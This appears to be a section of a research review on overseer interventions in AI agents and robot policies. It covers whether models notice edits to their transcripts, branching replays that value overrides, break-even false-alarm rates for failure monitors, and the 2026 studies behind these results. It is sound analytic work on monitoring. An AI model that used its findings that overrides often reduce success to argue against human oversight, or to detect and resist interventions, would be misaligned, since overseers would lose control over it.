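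The same words can affect a model differently depending on what it was about to write. The assistant version of Llama tends to settle on a food before it writes anything when asked to think of one. When G. and Lindsey made it begin its answer with "Haggis is", its entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. This resembles an overseer replacing an agent's action with one that is sensible but doesn't fit the agent's plan.

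Llama could also report a prefill when asked, but through a different mechanism. When G. and Lindsey altered its stored representation of the user's request to match the inserted topic, the probability that it reported a prefill fell below 1% in four of five subjects. The part of the change related to surprise had no effect on this answer. A model may therefore become less certain after an edit without being able to report the edit, or may report it for reasons other than that uncertainty.

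### Recognition is not the same as worse performance

Neither study shows that models do worse work after an edit. A less certain model might make more mistakes, or it might reasonably be keeping more options open. Returning to a preferred game is not a failure. The effect could be weaker or stronger in agents, which G. and Lindsey didn't test, because agents' transcripts mix their own text with files and tool results.

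A direct test would start two runs from identical files, with transcripts that contain the same facts, one in the agent's own words and the other in another model's. A difference in success would then come from the wording, rather than from the state of the files or missing information. Another model's history doesn't always prevent success, since the expert model that Lauffer and colleagues brought in partway through runs still fixed some of the bugs.

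Agents can also do badly when an intervention is openly labelled, as the denials in LEANGUARD and MENTOR were. These agents often lacked a permitted next step, and in DynaGuard's case the overseer wouldn't accept one.

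## Do overrides improve outcomes on balance?

An override can rescue a run that was about to fail, or spoil one that was about to succeed. Its value in a state s is the expected outcome with the override minus the expected outcome if the agent continues from the same state:

value(s) = E[outcome | override in s] − E[outcome | continue from s]

Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of success if it carries on, and a 50% chance if the overseer first moves its arm back. The override raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. In a state where the robot would succeed 90% of the time by itself, an override that leaves it with a 50% chance lowers the chance of success by 40 points. A monitor that predicts failure estimates only the chance of success without an override. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) conclude that an overseer needs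 the difference between the chances of success with and without the override, not the risk of failure.

### Replaying a run and branching

An ordinary log never contains both outcomes, but a developer with a simulator can obtain them in four steps:

1. Run the agent normally and save the complete state at regular points, including the policy's internal state.
2. Restore a saved point and check that an unchanged replay matches the original run.
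3. From that point, run several branches in which the agent continues and several in which the overseer steps in.
4. Compare the average outcomes.

For a language-model agent, replaying the recorded actions can rebuild both the environment and the transcript. Comparing runs with and without the override measures its total effect, including any help it gives, the time it uses and the unfamiliar states that follow, but doesn't separate these effects.

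*RESCUE* applied this method to two policies that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. It used 128,340 branches and 1,562 base runs, 262 of which failed. All 3,000 test replays reproduced the recorded movements exactly. The override was a fixed script that froze the arm, sometimes lowered it and opened the gripper, then pulled the arm back and returned control to the policy. The script took 20 or 30 of the 220 steps allowed.

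A saved point counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at 50% or more. The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable point.

| Policy and condition | Failed runs | Recoverable if the policy continues | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
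| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable by one method or the other. Most branches included small random disturbances, but luck doesn't explain the improvement. When *RESCUE* removed the disturbances from 61 of these failures, continuing never succeeded, while the script still made 31 recoverable.

In the last two rows, where the policy's movements were noisy, the same script made fewer failures recoverable. Bad luck may have caused many of these failures, so that simply continuing was often enough and the script only used up time. The value of an override therefore depends on the state, what the overseer does there, and how well the agent would have done without the override. These counts cover only failed runs, so they leave out any successful runs that the script would have made fail.

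### How many false alarms can a monitor afford?

A simpler response to an alarm is to stop the run, reset the scene and start again. *RESCUE* assigns a penalty of 1 to each reset and c to each step, with c chosen so that the penalties in a typical successful run add up to 0.1.

Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the monitor catches, and f the share of good runs it interrupts. A failed run lasts T_f steps, and the alarm comes at step t_d on average. Catching a failure saves only c(T_f − t_d), because the robot needs a reset either way.

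A false alarm costs a reset plus a whole new attempt at the task. Let C be the average cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor, including any resets after failures. The interrupted run would have finished at step T_s, but the false alarm stopped it at step t_fa, which saves c(T_s − t_fa). The monitor breaks even when its false alarms cost as much as its correct alarms save:

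(1 − p) f [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)] = p d c (T_f − t_d)

Solving for f gives the highest false-alarm rate the monitor can afford:

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d c (T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's gripper had barely moved for some time. On the altered tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of runs, and the monitor caught 87.9% of the failures, at step 133 of 220 on average. With c at about 0.00103, each catch saved 87 steps, worth 0.090. Each false alarm cost 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241. The break-even rate is therefore

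f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241, or about 1.0%

The monitor's threshold was meant to give a rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor resulted in 0.0835 more resets per completed task than never intervening.

Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would do more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0–3.3%, with the exact limit depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came. For OpenVLA-OFT, good runs outnumbered failures by about six to one, and one unnecessary reset did more than five times as much harm as even an immediate catch could prevent.

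These limits depend on how heavily a run is weighted relative to a reset. *RESCUE* counted a typical successful run as equivalent to between 0.05 and 0.5 resets, and the monitor still made outcomes worse at every value tested. But overrides are more likely to help when failures are common. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, one learned monitor saved the equivalent of 0.043 resets per task.

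A monitor can score well on detection even when acting on its alarms has no clear benefit. *RESCUE* tested five monitors across several settings, 15 combinations in total. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on five common measures of accuracy and timing, but none of the 15 combinations showed a clear benefit from acting on the alarms over never intervening. The 75 checks overlap, so they are not independent. Every failed run in the study also reached the time limit, which makes failures easy to recognise late on, and a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly.

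Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no monitor clearly beat running the two main policies without intervention. When *RESCUE* set the thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the test.

Gentler overrides can do better. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated household robot that plans blocks of 50 actions. A separate model predicts what the cameras should see as the robot carries out the plan. If the images differ too much from the prediction, the policy rewrites the rest of the block. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of rewriting it, each from the same saved point.

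The override here is a new plan that the robot's own policy makes from newer images, which is a much smaller interruption than a reset. Replacing the whole remaining plan rescued 13.2% of runs and spoiled 6.8%. Keeping more of the old plan when the alarm was weaker rescued 16.9% and spoiled 2.8%. In runs without artificial disturbances, the full system raised success from 61.4% to 68.9%.

### Rescues and disruptions in language-model agents

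Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail. On new tasks, it rated a failing case as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the model predicted failure, the overseer either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. Agents had 15 steps per task, and the overseer could intervene up to three times.

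Vasudev and colleagues tested this on HotPotQA and GAIA, two sets of questions that require research, and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Each cell shows the agent's success rate alone, then its success rate with the best of four versions of the overseer.

| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
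| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Choosing the best of four versions after the fact favours the overseer, but even the best version never improved results on the two question sets. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed on their own, it improved results by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Only the largest gain has much statistical support, and it is close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

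To explain the pattern, Vasudev and colleagues divide the effect into rescues and disruptions. Let p be the agent's failure rate alone, r the share of those failures that the overseer turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

p r − (1 − p) d

which is positive only if

p > d/(r + d)

In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen alone answered 58 correctly. The overseer corrected 7 of the 42 wrong answers and disrupted 11 of the 58 right ones, so the rescue rate r was 16.7% and the disruption rate d was 19.0%. At those rates, intervening would improve accuracy only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. Qwen failed 42% of the time, and intervening reduced the number of correct answers from 58 to 54.

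In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the overseer rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and disrupted about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At these rates, overrides improve outcomes on balance only if more than 82% of runs would fail without them. The failure rate without overrides was 89%, so the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, close to the measured gain of 4.7.

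The formula always gives the right sign for the runs that supplied r and d, because it is simple arithmetic on their outcomes. It predicts results only when a developer applies the pilot's rates to later tasks, and the ALFWorld disruption rate came from the roughly one run in nine that succeeded. The paper's pooled counts for the two question sets also conflict with its main results, because they include more rescues than disruptions for Qwen and GLM, which would have meant gains. The success rates in the table are therefore better evidence than the paper's estimates of r and d for each model.

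Predicting more accurately which runs will fail would help only a little. If the overseer had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better answer would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, but that requires a perfect judge and a second full run.

### Predicting failure or predicting the value of help

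Two runs can be equally likely to fail even though help would make only one of them succeed. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much worse an overseer does when it treats such runs alike. The overseer could let an ALFWorld agent continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. In the online test, success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and the score dropped by 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step.

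Ignoring the penalty for steps, suppose the agent will fail in both state A and state B if it continues. Handing off to an expert would succeed in A, scoring 0.95, but fail in B, scoring −1.05. Quitting scores 0 in either state. If A and B are equally common, the best policy is to hand off in A and quit in B, which averages 0.475. An overseer that considers only the agent's risk of failure has to treat the two states the same. Always handing off averages −0.05, so its best option is always to quit.

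Zhang and colleagues replayed each run to a saved point and tried all three actions from there. They then trained overseers to choose an action using the information available at that point. They measured regret, the score of the best branch minus the score of the branch the overseer chose.

In the main comparison, only the quantity that the overseer learned to predict changed. The inputs, the learning method and the procedure for setting thresholds stayed the same.

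| What the overseer learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| The score if the agent continued | 0.451 |
| The score with the expert minus the score without | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| The score with the expert | 0.094 |

Predicting both scores, with a slightly different decision rule, lowered regret to 0.069. Predicting the difference between the two scores did worse than predicting the expert's score alone, because the difference doesn't show when to quit. In state B, for example, the difference shows that the expert is about as bad as continuing, but not that both are bad.

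Recalibrating a risk score doesn't solve the problem. Calibration makes a score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance of failure, but it normally doesn't change the order in which the score ranks states, so A and B still look alike. Zhang and colleagues reduced the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret didn't change. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%.

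These comparisons used an expert that nearly always chose the right action. When Zhang and colleagues limited the expert's help to two or three steps, only the overseer that predicted both scores still outperformed the one that predicted failure. The benefit was also small on mathematics and research questions, where the only help was having the same model check its answer.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, the overseer could hand a task to an expert, GPT-5.4, which then kept it until the end. The overseer trained on the value of help handed off 35% of tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. The overseer trained on failure handed off 48%, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. Handing off every task gave a 40% success rate. The better overseer still scored only 0.030 above quitting every task immediately, because a failure lowers the score as much as a success raises it.

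The two studies of language-model agents conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of override. In the first, the overseer could offer only another attempt or a vague warning, and the original agent had to continue afterwards. In the second, a more capable model finished the job, so the original agent never had to act after the override.

### How much of the harm comes from unfamiliar states?

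Little of the harm measured so far is clear evidence of distribution shift. A reset in *RESCUE* starts a fresh attempt at the same kind of task, so it doesn't put the policy in a new kind of state. The harm comes from the reset itself and the repeated work.

Lost work matters for coding agents too. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped runs that a monitor flagged as likely to fail and restarted the same model with an empty history. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks without interruptions. When the monitor was set to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, the model solved 66.8% if it restarted without the stopped run's code changes and 71.8% if it could inspect and reuse them.

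Of the good runs that the monitor stopped by mistake, 27.5% failed when restarted from scratch, compared with 8.8% when the restart had access to the earlier changes. Neither kind of restart kept the old conversation, so an unfamiliar transcript can't explain the difference. Restarting with the earlier changes used more computing, partly because the stopped run was allowed to finish its edits first.

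Lost time probably also explains part of MiniMax's collapse in the study by Vasudev and colleagues. On HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. In one example with Qwen, the agent knew at once which star of the TV series *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. After the overseer interrupted it, the agent began searching and ran out of steps before giving the answer. A larger step limit would have shown how many of these agents were only delayed.

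The experiments with different warnings are harder to interpret. Removing the warning changed success on HotPotQA by 1 to 2.3 points, up for some models and down for others. But when the overseer lets an action stand, it adds only the warning, so without the warning Qwen should have done about as well as it did alone. It scored 52.0%, compared with 57.0% alone. Chance could account for that difference, so smaller differences between warnings mean little.

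In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of advice's content from the effect of inserting text. They trained a coding agent to write critiques of its own mistakes, then restarted it from the same saved points with different critiques in its history.

| Critique in the history | Recovered | Broke a working test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
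| Generic, same length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Confident but wrong | 25.6% | 18.9% |

The generic text did no harm compared with no critique, while wrong advice lowered recovery by 14 points. Inserted text therefore does not always disrupt an agent, at least one that has learned to expect critiques. Delaying the full critique by five turns also lowered recovery, by 16.9 points.

Advice that helps one agent can hurt another. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier method in which a stronger model comments on a coding agent's work in progress. The method raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter agent by 4.2 points but lowered that of a 27-billion-parameter agent by 3.2. They suggest that the comments interrupted the larger agent's reasoning. In that case the changed transcript would have caused the drop, but the advice may also have been worse than the agent's own plan.

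The case for distribution shift is stronger in robotics. In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy generate a series of future images before it started a task. After a deliberately caused failure, the system picked one of these images as the robot's next goal, which steered it back towards a familiar situation. The success rate rose from 56.3% to 74.0% without retraining the part of the policy that produces movements.

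*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) used an even simpler method: the arm retraces its recent path before the policy tries again. In simulation, this cut failures by 19–48% on the tasks where three policies failed most. The effect was smaller on tasks they already completed 85–99% of the time. In *RoboRecover*, going back to an earlier state worked about as well as a learned correction (77.0% vs. 75.5% success) when a monitor chose when to intervene.

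These results suggest that a robot does worse in unfamiliar states and that returning it to familiar ones helps. But returning also undoes physical mistakes and gives the robot another try, which may explain some of the benefit. The robot also entered the unfamiliar states because of failures or disturbances, rather than because an overseer put it there.

The comparison by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing overrides themselves. The full rewrite changed the robot's commands more abruptly than the adaptive one (a jump of 0.171 versus 0.072) and spoiled more than twice as many runs. Abrupt changes may push the robot into states it handles badly, but the full rewrite also discarded more of a plan that might have been right.

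None of these studies measures what share of the harm comes from distribution shift. To isolate that share, a study could extend each overridden run by the time it lost, then compare an agent trained on post-override states with an otherwise similar agent that wasn't. If the agent trained on those states did better after the same overrides, lost time and bad advice couldn't explain the difference.

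### When an override prevents rare, severe harm

The scores in these studies mainly reflect whether the agent finished its task. A failed run in *RESCUE* wastes time and requires a reset, and a wrong answer on HotPotQA means one missed question. An overseer that stops an agent from deleting a customer's records may be worth having even if the agent finishes fewer tasks.

The break-even formula can include such harm. Suppose that every failure in the OpenVLA-OFT example also did damage equivalent to one reset, and that every correct alarm came in time to prevent it. Each catch would then save 1.090 instead of 0.090. Each false alarm would lose 1.400, because the new attempt might also end in damage. The monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of about 10.9%, so at its actual rate of 7.25% it would be worthwhile.

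For rarer accidents, whether an overseer is worth using depends mostly on how bad the accidents are. If an overseer lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points and prevents one accident in every 10,000 runs, it is worth using when the accident is worse than losing 300 completed tasks. A test of 300 ordinary runs would have only a 3% chance of including even one such accident, so it would probably show only the drop in success.

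A developer can instead choose dangerous moments as the starting points for branches. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes a template that keeps the history up to a risky decision, then has the overseer ask for approval, narrow the action or block it. The possible results include safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion and unnecessary refusal, so they reflect both the harm an override prevents and the legitimate work it stops.
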